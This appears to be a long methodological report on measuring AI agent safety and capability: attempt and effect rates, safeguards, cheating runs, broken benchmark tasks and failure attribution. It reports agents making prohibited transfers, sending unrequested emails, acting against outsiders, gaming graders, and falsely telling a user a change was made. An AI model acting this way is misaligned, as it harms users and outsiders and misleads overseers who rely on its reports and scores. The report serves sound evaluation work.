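Suppose a second agent meets 400 such requests in 1,000 runs. It attempts the refund in 80, the payment system blocks 60, and 20 take effect. Its rates per exposed run and per attempt are the same as the first agent's, but its rate per launched run is 2%, twice as high. The second agent may be better at its job, completing the identity check more often and so reaching the refund stage more often. An agent that usually crashes or gives up early will look safe per launched run because it rarely gets that far.

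Dividing by exposed runs isn't always fair, because an agent can create its own exposure. Suppose an agent opens the payment system when nobody has asked for a refund. Each time it does, it adds an exposed run to its denominator, and if it does nothing wrong in most of these runs, its rate of harm per exposed run falls. Evaluators can avoid this by building the hazard into the task. Before any run, Olieslagers and colleagues declare which harms each errand makes possible, so the denominator doesn't depend on the assistant's route.

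### Why attempts and effects need separate counts

The rate of effects per launched run is the product of exposure, the attempt rate and the chance that an attempt succeeds. For the ledger, that is 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.01.

Bouke gives the same decomposition for a single step of a run. If a is the probability that the agent attempts a prohibited action at that step, and b is the probability that the attempt takes effect, the probability of an effect is

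e = a × b.

Halving either factor halves e. A developer can lower a through training and instructions, while whoever runs the environment can lower b through permissions and isolation. Bouke warns that the two factors don't cleanly separate the agent's influence from the environment's. An agent that has just been blocked may try something else or stop trying, so the environment affects a. The agent also chooses which action to attempt, and some are easier to block than others, so the agent affects b.

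A safeguard also protects much less well against an agent that keeps trying, even if it is equally good at stopping each attempt. If each attempt has an independent 25% chance of taking effect, an agent that makes three attempts will succeed at least once in 57.8% of cases (1 − 0.75³).

The next table shows what an evaluator misses by counting only attempts or only effects. The figures are per 1,000 runs and assume that the safeguard doesn't change how often the agent tries.

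| Setup | Runs with an attempt | Runs with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Careless agent, safeguard on | 40 | 10 |
| Careless agent, safeguard off | 40 | 40 |
| Careful agent, safeguard off | 10 | 10 |

If blocked attempts count as safe, the careless agent with a safeguard ties with the careful agent without one. A buyer wouldn't learn that the careless agent would do four times as much harm if the safeguard failed. If blocked attempts count as harm, the careless agent gets the same score with and without the safeguard, so the safeguard appears worthless.

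Olieslagers and colleagues' study of consumer assistants counts only actions that took effect. The assistant Fo committed a violation in 20 of 173 runs without its guardrails and in 10 of 172 with them, although the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. According to the transcripts, Fo still decided to send much the same unrequested emails with the guardrails on, but the guardrails held the messages until the user had answered. Fo's 94% trust rate is therefore a fair description of the product, but a weaker guide to how Fo would act where no guardrail applies. In those situations, such as accepting a meeting on the user's behalf, the study found that Fo overstepped as readily as the version without guardrails.

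Safeguards can also block actions that the user wants. On tasks where the user had given permission, the assistant did what it should in 93% of runs without guardrails and 91% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In most of the messages that the privacy guardrail changed, it removed a detail the user had asked to share, and the grades did not reflect this.

Few evaluations publish enough to separate these effects. Of the 102 in Bouke's audit, 11 recorded blocked attempts separately from those that took effect, 12 did so partially, and 79 did not. The figure of 79 is approximate, for the same reasons as the audit's timeout count.

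### An attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%

Comparing the same agent with blocking on and with blocking off is often useful. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) did this in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, using a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. One version of the bank blocked prohibited transfers, and the other recorded them but let them through. On requests that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of runs, and such a transfer took effect in 41% of runs.

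Yu and colleagues measured attempts in the version that blocked transfers and effects in the version that didn't, so dividing the two figures doesn't show that half of all attempts succeed. That conclusion would be justified if both figures came from the same runs, which is how Bouke treats them. Yu and colleagues interpret the gap between the figures as the number of attempts a safeguard stopped, but it can't show this, because the permissive version had no block to stop an attempt.

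The model may have behaved differently in the two versions, and in one example in the paper, it took different actions in response to the same request. The denominators may also differ. Yu and colleagues report 50 runs per condition in one place and 100 runs for this comparison in another. If the model attempted a violation in 41 of 50 runs in each version, its attempt rate would be 82%, and the 41 violations that took effect would be 41% of the 100 runs in both versions together. The gap would then come entirely from dividing by 100 instead of 50. The published percentages fit this explanation but don't prove it.

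The study's general point doesn't depend on the 41%. In the version that blocked every prohibited transfer it detected, the model attempted such a transfer in 82% of runs, but an evaluator who looked only at the account balances would have seen almost nothing wrong. Bouke cites another evaluation that counted both attempts and effects in the same runs. One model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs, an attempt rate of 92%, and succeeded in three, an effect rate of 12%. Of the runs with an attempt, 13% ended in an effect.

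### Blocks that don't indicate bad behaviour

A blocked action is evidence of a harmful tendency only if the agent knew, or should have known, that the action was forbidden. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) studied blocks that the agents had no way to anticipate. They ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 under three security policies, without telling the agents about the restrictions. The strictest policy allowed network access only to approved addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. An agent could therefore be blocked when it tried to download an ordinary software package, even though it had done nothing wrong.

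Under the strictest policy, 675 of 2,051 runs, or 33%, contained at least one blocked action. The denominator includes only runs with complete evidence about blocks, which excludes 1,153 of the 3,204 runs in the design for each policy (three per task). The share over all runs could be as low as 21.1%, if none of the excluded runs contained a block, or as high as 57.1%, if all did. If the excluded runs are mostly long ones, which have more opportunities to meet a block, the true share is probably above 33%.

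The share also depends on the mix of tasks. It was 14.4% on tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the policy, 51.6% where that solution failed but another was possible, and 67.8% where the policy made the task impossible. A benchmark with more impossible tasks would record more blocked actions from the same agents.

Most of the agents in this study carried on after a block, whereas the ledger treats a block as the end of the run. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the success rate fell from 72.5% without restrictions to 65.1% under the strictest policy. Timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% of runs and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%, while early stops hardly changed. Evaluators should therefore record whether a block occurred separately from how the run ended, because a run with a block and a later timeout would otherwise be counted as only one of them.

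Davidovich and colleagues include the seven impossible tasks in the denominator of their main results, and every agent fails them under the strictest policy. With these tasks included, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate is 18.3 points lower under that policy than with no restrictions, and Grok 4.5's is 7.1 points lower. Without them, the drops are 13.5 and 2.4 points. A company that will give its agents such tasks under such a policy needs the larger figures, but the smaller ones are better for judging how well an agent adapts when a permitted solution exists.

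Model providers can also block an agent. Across all three policies, safety filters at Anthropic and OpenAI flagged 98 of 9,612 runs and ended 73 of them, 70 of which counted as failures. Davidovich and colleagues keep these runs in the denominator because any customer using the same service would meet the same filters. In the unrestricted results, this lowered each agent's success rate by at most 2.2 points. A flag alone shouldn't count as a failure, because OpenAI's harness automatically retried flagged requests, and of the 43 flagged runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 continued to the end and 23 passed.

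### When the hazard never arises

An evaluator can plan a hazard that never arises because the agent takes an unexpected route. In the clinic experiment by Kadu and colleagues, the session's location changes only after the agent has opened the page showing the old location, so an agent that never opens that page never meets the hazard.

Even exposure can be hard to establish. Kadu and colleagues log separately whether the software served the page and whether the page's image reached the model. Neither record shows that the model noticed the location, so calling a run "exposed" means only that the information was delivered.

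Suppose an evaluator launches 20 runs. The location never changes in four of them, and the agent books correctly in two of the other 16. Three ways of counting the four runs give quite different success rates.

| Treatment of the four runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as passes, because the agent made no outdated booking | 6 / 20 | 30% |
| Left out | 2 / 16 | 12.5% |
| Counted as failures | 2 / 20 | 10% |

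Counting runs in which the agent never met the hazard as passes is the least defensible option, because it rewards an agent for getting lost before the test begins. Kadu and colleagues count a run in which the change never happens as a failure in one design and replace it in others. Counting it as a failure makes sense if the agent was supposed to open the page and the evaluator wants to measure the whole task. Replacing it is better for measuring how the agent responds to a change, but the result then applies only to runs that reach the change, and the evaluator should publish how many did not.

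The 16 valid runs in the example match a real result from Kadu and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 runs without a reminder to check the original record, in 2 of 16 with the reminder, and in 15 of 16 when the review page displayed the new location. The location changed in all three conditions, so exposure to the change can't explain the difference.

Olieslagers and colleagues treat a hazard that never arose as a separate outcome. Some of their email tasks set the trap only after the assistant has written to someone. If it never writes, its trust result remains unmeasured, and the run counts as incomplete where the task scores completion. This happened in five runs, three by the base model GLM 5.3 Flash and one each by Fo with and without guardrails. Counting GLM's three runs as safe would have lowered its violation rate only from 41.1% to 40.4%, but how these runs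 are counted would matter much more for an agent that often gave up early.

A study's design can also make a prohibited action impossible. Yu and colleagues compared their agents with the same models in a chat without tools. A model without a transfer tool can't attempt a transfer, so its lack of prohibited transfers isn't evidence of restraint. For the chat models, they assessed written advice instead, which is a different outcome from attempted transfers.

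Finding no violations is also weaker evidence when fewer runs were exposed to the hazard. If an agent's true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Fo never followed instructions that a stranger had planted in a message, but only six of its runs contained such instructions, so the upper bound is 39%. Using all 172 of Fo's measured trust runs would give a bound of 1.7%, which would be misleading because 166 of those runs had no planted instructions to follow.

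### Counting actions, runs and incidents

One run can contain several blocked actions. Davidovich and colleagues found that network denials made up 90.5% of all blocked actions but occurred in only 74% of the runs with a blocked action. Runs with at least one network denial averaged 10.5 of them, while runs with at least one denial of administrator rights averaged 1.4 of that kind. Counting actions therefore gives most of the weight to the agents and tasks with the most retries.

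In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. Cyber Daily, a security news site, quotes the institute's totals of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) had such an action. There were 19 of these actions in total, an average of 0.16 per run, or 1.9 per affected run. Dividing 19 by 122 and calling the result a share of runs would give 15.6%, almost twice the correct figure.

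The run is usually the better unit for estimating how often the behaviour starts, because actions within a run aren't independent. An agent that has taken one unsanctioned step may be more likely to take another. The number of actions is a better measure of the burden on outsiders, but it depends on how investigators count them, since ten messages to one person could be ten actions or one.

The choice of unit also affects comparisons between models. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 35, so Mythos 5 took about seven times as many per run. The totals don't show whether Sol's two actions came from one run or two. If they came from one, Mythos 5 had nine affected runs (21%) and Sol had one (3%), a ratio of about seven. If they came from two, Mythos 5 had eight (19%) and Sol had two (6%),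 a ratio of about three.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports seven models. Five of them had no recorded actions, but those five had only 44 runs in total, or about nine each. A model with no recorded actions in nine runs could still have a true rate as high as 28%.

Whether the 19 actions took effect depends on how "effect" is defined. Bouke codes the incident as having an effect because the agents' actions reached outsiders. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the attempts were unsuccessful and that no harm is known to have resulted. Both descriptions can be correct, so an evaluator needs to say whether "effect" means that an action left the test environment or achieved its aim.

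The 8.2% is not a general rate for these models, because AISI tested them under unusually permissive conditions and all 122 runs come from the evaluation in which the problem appeared. The sources also differ on its scope. The passage Cyber Daily quotes refers to one challenge, while the passage Willison quotes refers to two.

Anthropic reviewed its own tests in July 2026. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports a preliminary count of three incidents across six runs, out of 141,006 that might have had internet access. About one run in 23,500 was affected, a rate roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's. We cannot infer from the lower rate that the agents in Anthropic's tests were more restrained, because many of those runs may never have presented an opportunity to act outside the test, whereas AISI had opened internet access on purpose.

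Incident reports also rarely show how many attempts failed. Bouke notes that a report written after an action has taken effect records the attempt that succeeded, and that the reports in the audit give neither the number of earlier attempts nor the number blocked. Estimating how common the behaviour is requires an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a count of every run. AISI has since built a large-scale evaluation of this kind and run it on eight models (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

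## Runs that cheat and tasks that are broken

A run can end normally and still get the wrong verdict. Sometimes the agent passes without doing the task, e.g., by finding the answer key. In other cases the task is broken, because its grader rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work, or its environment makes a correct solution impossible. An evaluator can rescore a single cheating run, but a broken task affects every agent that attempts it.

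### What counts as cheating

Writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task actually works, so that its success is no longer a valid measurement. They distinguish *solution contamination*, where the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, where its work scores well without fulfilling the task's purpose. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

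CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for passes that resulted from cheating. It found them in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were at least 0.1% for contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software vulnerabilities, the figure was at least 4.8%.

The rate of cheating also depends on whether the denominator is all runs or only the passes. If models had passed 20% of the CVE-Bench runs, cheating in 4.8% of all runs would account for 24% of the passes.

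### Three success rates from the same runs

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on short tasks and 100 on long ones. Without cheating, it would pass 90% of the short runs and 30% of the long ones, or 60% overall. But it cheats in 60 of the long runs, and the grader passes all 60. Of the other 40 long runs, 12 pass.

| Treatment of the 60 cheating runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 102 / 200 | 51.0% |
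| Discarded | 102 / 140 | 72.9% |
| Scored as successes | 162 / 200 | 81.0% |

Scoring cheating as failure shows how often the agent completes the task within the rules, which is what most users need to know. But it understates what the agent could do, because about 18 of the 60 runs would have passed if the agent had been unable to cheat.

If runs that cheat are scored as successes, the success rate measures how often the agent satisfies the grader. This is the right rate only if the evaluator decides that the supposed cheats were legitimate solutions the task's author hadn't foreseen. Otherwise it is an upper bound on the rate of legitimate success.

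Discarding the runs leaves 100 short runs and only 40 long ones, so the easy tasks dominate the average. By the same formula as for crashes, the rate is too high by 30% × (72.9 − 30), or 12.9 points.

In this example, averaging the pass rates of honest runs on short and long tasks (90% and 30%) would give the correct 60%, but only if the 40 honest long runs are typical. If the agent cheats when it gets stuck, the remaining honest runs are the ones that were going well. If it cheats in every long run, there are no honest runs from which to calculate a pass rate for long tasks.

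### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in its standard harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows.

METR was trying to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Like AISI's 80% horizon, it is a length of task in human working time, but for a predicted 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation normally launches six runs per task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from task length. If the curve uses the logarithm of length, the chance of success on a task of length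 t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the formula gives one half.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Scored as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

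All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The gap is smaller in success rates. With β set to 1 for illustration, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours imply success rates of 41%, 82% and 94% on a 16-hour task. The horizon is so sensitive because METR has few tasks long enough to show where success falls to 50%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, which gives 30 runs at six runs per task.

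Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The curve therefore extrapolates from mostly shorter tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, since an undetected cheating run still counts as a success. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, as they did in ImpossibleBench.

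METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Finding and preventing cheating

Reading every trajectory by hand would take too long, so CAISI uses language models as reviewers (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each reviewer receives the trajectory, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating for that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The reviewer rates its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10. CAISI averages the ratings from several reviewers and reports cases that average at least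 5.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, then having people check the flags and refine the criteria. At this stage, it is easier to remove false alarms than to find missed cases. Telling reviewers the intended solution made them more reliable, particularly on security challenges with unusual solutions.

Evaluators who prevent cheating don't have to decide how to score it. CAISI advises them to remove material that reveals solutions, protect the files used in grading, fix bugs that permit unintended solutions, and consider extra checks that the agent doesn't know about. It now runs coding evaluations offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites, because blocking all internet access would also prevent legitimate work.

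The instructions should state the rules that the evaluator will enforce. CAISI found that some of its prompts omitted necessary rules, while others banned reasonable research. If a rule is ambiguous, a comparison between two models may partly measure how each interprets it. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the reviewers.

If cheating still occurs but is rare, CAISI suggests that evaluators may be able to discard the affected runs. If it is common across a benchmark, CAISI suggests adding a judge model to the scoring system and marking the runs as failures. Discarding is harmless when 0.3% of runs involve cheating, because even counting them all as successes instead of failures would change the overall success rate by only 0.3 points. But if the evaluator chooses the treatment separately for each model, a model that cheats rarely and one that cheats often will have different estimands.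 It would be better to choose one treatment per benchmark and publish the number of cheating runs.

CAISI also wants benchmark developers to specify what agents may use. It was allowing internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and it had to read other evaluators' published trajectories to discover that they were not.

### Repairing, removing or keeping a broken task

Leaving a broken task in keeps new scores comparable with older ones, but the error affects some agents more than others. Removing the task eliminates its wrong verdicts, but also whatever it was supposed to test. A repaired task still tests the same subject, but someone has to decide what the task should have been, and older scores no longer apply to the new version.

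Buchanan and colleagues measured the effect of repairing Terminal-Bench tasks. The benchmark had gone through human review, automated auditing and tests for exploits before its release, yet within months there were more than 50 open defect reports from users. The team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as version 2.1. In 16 of the 28, the instructions did not match the grader. Twelve had stopped working properly because outside software or web content had changed, and eight had environment problems such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one defect.

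The team then ran 19 agents on both versions. Individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, and the two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. Agents moved by up to three places in the ranking, with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rising three. The rank correlation between the versions, where 1 would mean an identical order, was 0.958, with a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979. The old version was therefore adequate for telling strong agents from weak ones, but unreliable for choosing between close competitors.

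Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents passed each of the five at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than half the time afterward, mainly because the old graders had rejected valid solutions. But pass rates fell on ten of the 28 tasks. In one, the grader had accepted wrong outputs because a fault left it without a correct answer to compare against. Fixing the fault lowered the pass rate from 53.3% to 36.7%.

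The published rates also show how different the results would have been if the 28 tasks had been removed instead of repaired. Across all agents, the average pass rate on those tasks was 34.6% before the repairs and 48.1% after. Suppose an agent matches those averages and passes 70% of the other 61 tasks.

| Treatment of the 28 tasks | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| Kept as they were | 58.9% |
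| Repaired | 63.1% |
| Removed | 70.0% |

Removing the defective tasks raises this agent's score by 11.1 points, while repairing them raises it by 4.2. Most of the difference arises because these tasks were also difficult. Terminal-Bench rated 19 of them hard and only two easy. Dropping such tasks removes defects from a benchmark but also makes it easier.

Repairs can also make a task easier than its author intended. When the instructions don't match what the grader checks, the maintainer can tell the agent exactly what is checked or change the grader to accept any correct solution. Z.ai told the agent what is checked in its own revision of Terminal-Bench. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the grader, because describing the checks can give away part of the solution.

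### The denominator of the SWE-bench Verified audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited were flawed. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark of 500 problems, because OpenAI audited only those that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs.

At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any issue they flagged. The percentages correspond to 82 flawed problems. In 49 of them, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected working solutions. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had various other faults.

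The audit therefore establishes that 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. The share for the whole benchmark would be 59.4% only if flaws were equally common among the 362 problems OpenAI didn't audit. That is unlikely, because OpenAI selected problems with failures, and tests that reject correct solutions cause failures. If 5% of the unaudited problems were flawed, the total would be about 100, or 20%.

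Auditing only problems that a model often fails also makes overly lenient tests hard to find, because incomplete solutions pass them and the problem may never enter the sample. The 16.4% is thus a lower bound on all defects and provides very little information about wrongly awarded passes.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, used a broader search and a clearer denominator. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI reports these as 27.4% and 34.1% of the whole benchmark. The figures comparable to the earlier 59.4% are the shares of flagged tasks, 69.9% and 87.1%. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the main issue engineers chose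 most often was that the tests were too lenient.

Keeping flawed problems can also reward a model for having seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and found signs that the model had memorized details from its training. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible without such knowledge, an agent that lacked it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so it was no longer clear whether further gains would reflect skill or memorization.

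OpenAI abandoned the benchmark instead of repairing it. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation after the second audit. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Fixing the exclusion rules before seeing results

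Kadu and colleagues fix their validity rules before any run. To see roughly how much this can matter, suppose a benchmark has 80 sound tasks and 20 broken ones whose graders pass or fail every agent at random. Agents A and B each pass 60 sound tasks and 10 broken ones, so both score 70%.

The evaluator now inspects only A's failures and removes the 10 broken tasks among them. A's score becomes 70/90, or 77.8%. B had passed about five of those 10 tasks by chance, so its score becomes 65/90, or 72.2%. The agents are equally good, and the 5.6-point difference arises because the evaluator inspected only A's failures. Removing all 20 broken tasks would give both agents the correct score of 75%.

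Rules fixed in advance prevent this. They also stop the evaluator from picking the most convenient score, though they can't make a fragile estimate robust. METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure, so METR didn't have to choose between 11 hours and 270 hours after seeing what each would imply about GPT-5.6 Sol.

The objection is that nobody can list every defect beforehand. CAISI found cases of cheating only by reading trajectories, and it warns that new models may find new ways to cheat. METR also checks for cheating after the runs finish. Twelve of the Terminal-Bench defects came from outside changes made after release, so no review before release could have found them. Under a rule that ignored everything discovered later, evaluators would knowingly keep wrong verdicts.

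The objection is correct about particular defects, but an evaluator can still state in advance what counts as a defect, who decides, and what happens to the affected runs. Reviewers should examine passes as well as failures and apply each decision to every agent. Where possible, they should judge a task before seeing how any agent did on it. The engineers in OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro audit formed a view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they consulted the trajectories. They weren't entirely blind, because they knew that an automated filter had flagged the task.

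Buchanan and colleagues rerun each task's known correct solution, which reveals a task that has stopped working whether or not any agent has failed it. Their automated auditor is less dependable on its own. Its published accuracy implies that it flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired. Automatically removing every flagged task would therefore have discarded about 15 tasks that the maintainers left alone and kept eight that needed repair.

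Buchanan and colleagues also use different repair rules for different types of defect. When a repair changes a task's difficulty, they document the change instead of adjusting the task to restore its old pass rate. They recommend publishing each revision as a numbered release with a public record of what changed, so readers can tell which version produced a score.

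## Metrics computed only on failed runs

Developers who want to know why an agent fails usually study only its failed runs. A *conditional metric* is a rate computed only on a selected group of runs, such as the failed ones. Common conditional metrics for failed runs are the share of failures due to each cause, how often a method finds the step where a run went wrong, and how often agents recover after an error.

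Metrics computed only on failed runs are mainly useful for debugging. Soni's *ToolFailBench* points out that a single aggregate score can hide where an agent failed. An agent that never calls a tool it needs may have the same pass rate as one that calls the tool and ignores the result, but the two need different fixes. Failure-only metrics are much less suitable for comparing agents or predicting performance in use, because they leave out how often runs fail.

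### Shares of failures and rates of failure

Suppose agent A fails 40% of its runs, and tool errors cause 50% of those failures. Agent B fails 10% of its runs, and tool errors cause 80% of those failures.

| Agent | Runs that fail | Share of failures due to tool errors | Runs that fail through tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 8% |

The last column is the product of the other two. B has a higher share of tool errors than A but fewer than half as many per run. If B is a new version of A, a developer who saw only the shares would conclude that tool use had got worse.

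The shares of failures due to each cause add up to 100%, so removing one cause raises the shares of all the others. If A's developer eliminated every failure not caused by tool errors, the share due to tool errors would rise to 100%, although tool errors would still affect 20% of runs.

The share is still the right figure for deciding what to repair first in one agent. A perfect repair of B's tool use could remove at most 80% of its failures. The rate shows how much users would gain from the repair, which is at most 8 percentage points in success rate for B and 20 for A.

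### What ThinkingBox counts as a tool failure

Microsoft reports that "tool usage" accounted for 77.5% of failed ThinkingBox runs, averaged over 12 models. A failed run belongs in this category if a tool returned an error, a precondition wasn't met or a lookup found nothing, and the agent didn't effectively recover. Using tools isn't enough on its own, since almost any run in this benchmark has to use them. The paper by Li and colleagues gives a newer average of 79.9% over 14 models.

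Both averages give every model equal weight, however often it failed. The table multiplies the published shares by the models' failure rates.

| Model | Runs that failed | Share of failures labelled tool usage | All runs with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 97.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 96.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.9% | 78.1% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 95.3% | 65.8% | 62.7% |

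Of the 14 models, Astra has the highest share and Mistral-Large-3 the second lowest, but Mistral-Large-3 has the highest tool-failure rate. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the share rose by 18 points while the rate fell by about 21. Microsoft's post reports a somewhat higher pass rate for Opus 4.6. That would put its tool-failure rate at about 48%, still well above Opus 5's.

The order in which Li and colleagues check for causes also raises the share of failures they attribute to tool usage. They look first for an unrecovered tool problem, and they consider a missing change to the records, an incomplete reply or a wrong change only if they find none. In one run, an employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked for write access. The system rejected the change because he already had access. The agent didn't replace his old access or file the required support ticket, but told him it had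 upgraded his access. This run counts as a tool usage failure, although it also contains missing changes and a false report. Li and colleagues describe their categories as observable diagnostics, not unique causal explanations.

To learn whether tool errors make failure more likely, an evaluator would also need to know how often they occur in successful runs. Opus 5 averaged 1.68 tool errors per run across all its runs, two thirds of which passed, so many successful runs may have had at least one. If tool errors were equally common in passed and failed runs, they would be a poor explanation for the failures.

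### Comparing failures on different tasks

Two agents' failed runs usually come from different tasks, even if both agents attempted the same ones. Opus 5 never passed 106 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks in 20 attempts each, and these tasks account for about 62% of its failed runs. GPT-5.4 never passed 45 of the tasks, which account for about 26% of its failed runs. Most of Opus 5's failures are therefore on tasks it may be unable to do, while most of GPT-5.4's are on tasks it sometimes passes.

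The share of failures attributed to tool usage also varies by subject. Across models, Li and colleagues report 84.0% for travel tasks and 51.3% for car insurance tasks. An agent that is weak at travel could therefore have a higher overall share than one that is weak at insurance, even if both fail in the same ways within each subject.

Suppose tool errors cause 80% of travel failures and 50% of insurance failures for each of two agents. One agent has 80 travel failures and 20 insurance failures, so tool errors cause 74% of its failures overall. The other has 20 travel failures and 80 insurance failures, so its overall share is 56%. Weighting the two subjects equally gives 65% for both agents and removes the misleading difference.

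An evaluator can also compare the agents only on tasks that both sometimes fail. This controls for the task more closely, but it excludes every task that one agent never fails, and the agents may differ most on those tasks. If both agents ran every task equally often, dividing the number of tool failures by all runs is simpler, because that denominator covers the same tasks for both.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

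*Failure localisation* means identifying the step at which a failed run went wrong. In a long run, the symptom may appear well after the error. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning agent that recorded nightly room prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate arithmetic error in the budget but left the room prices wrong.

The benchmark contains 1,140 failed runs from five sources, including coding, travel planning and web tasks. Twenty-two graduate students marked the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. The runs average 156 steps, and the median run continues for 48 steps after the marked error.

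Zhang and colleagues tested six automated methods with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their own method found the exact step in 24.1% of runs, and the other five found it in 2.8% to 13.2%. Their method summarises each run in segments and uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps and any recorded instructions that one agent gave another. The language model compares them to decide whether an agent introduced the error or followed an instruction that was already wrong.

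A developer may not need the exact step. The best method came within five steps of it in 37.4% of runs, which could still save a lot of reading. It also named the responsible role, such as planner or verifier, in 51.1% of runs, but always guessing the most common role for each source would have been right in 40.3%.

The 24.1% depends on the mix of runs. Travel planning accounts for 685 of the 1,140 runs, and the method found the exact step in only 18.8% of those. Weighting the five sources equally raises the overall rate to 28.3%. The rate also depends on the model. On a sample of 200 runs, 40 from each source, the method scored 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 31.5% with Kimi K3, the highest score among the five models tested.

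People find the task difficult too. Two annotators who independently marked the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. Experts resolved the disagreements, and Zhang and colleagues dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs they reviewed because of ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. They had also excluded infrastructure failures. The rate could be lower in deployment, where these harder or less clear-cut cases remain.

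### Whether the marked step caused the failure

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether the mistakes language models identify in failed runs are where the agent loses its chance of success. They recreated the state of a coding task at different steps of a failed run, restarted the agent many times from each step, and counted how often it succeeded. If the agent succeeds in 60% of restarts from just before a step and 10% from just after it, it lost most of its chance of success at that step.

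In the main experiment, they did this for 47 failed runs and asked four judge models to name the first mistake in each. They then measured the chance of success before and after 95 of the named steps and found that it didn't drop at 64. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop.

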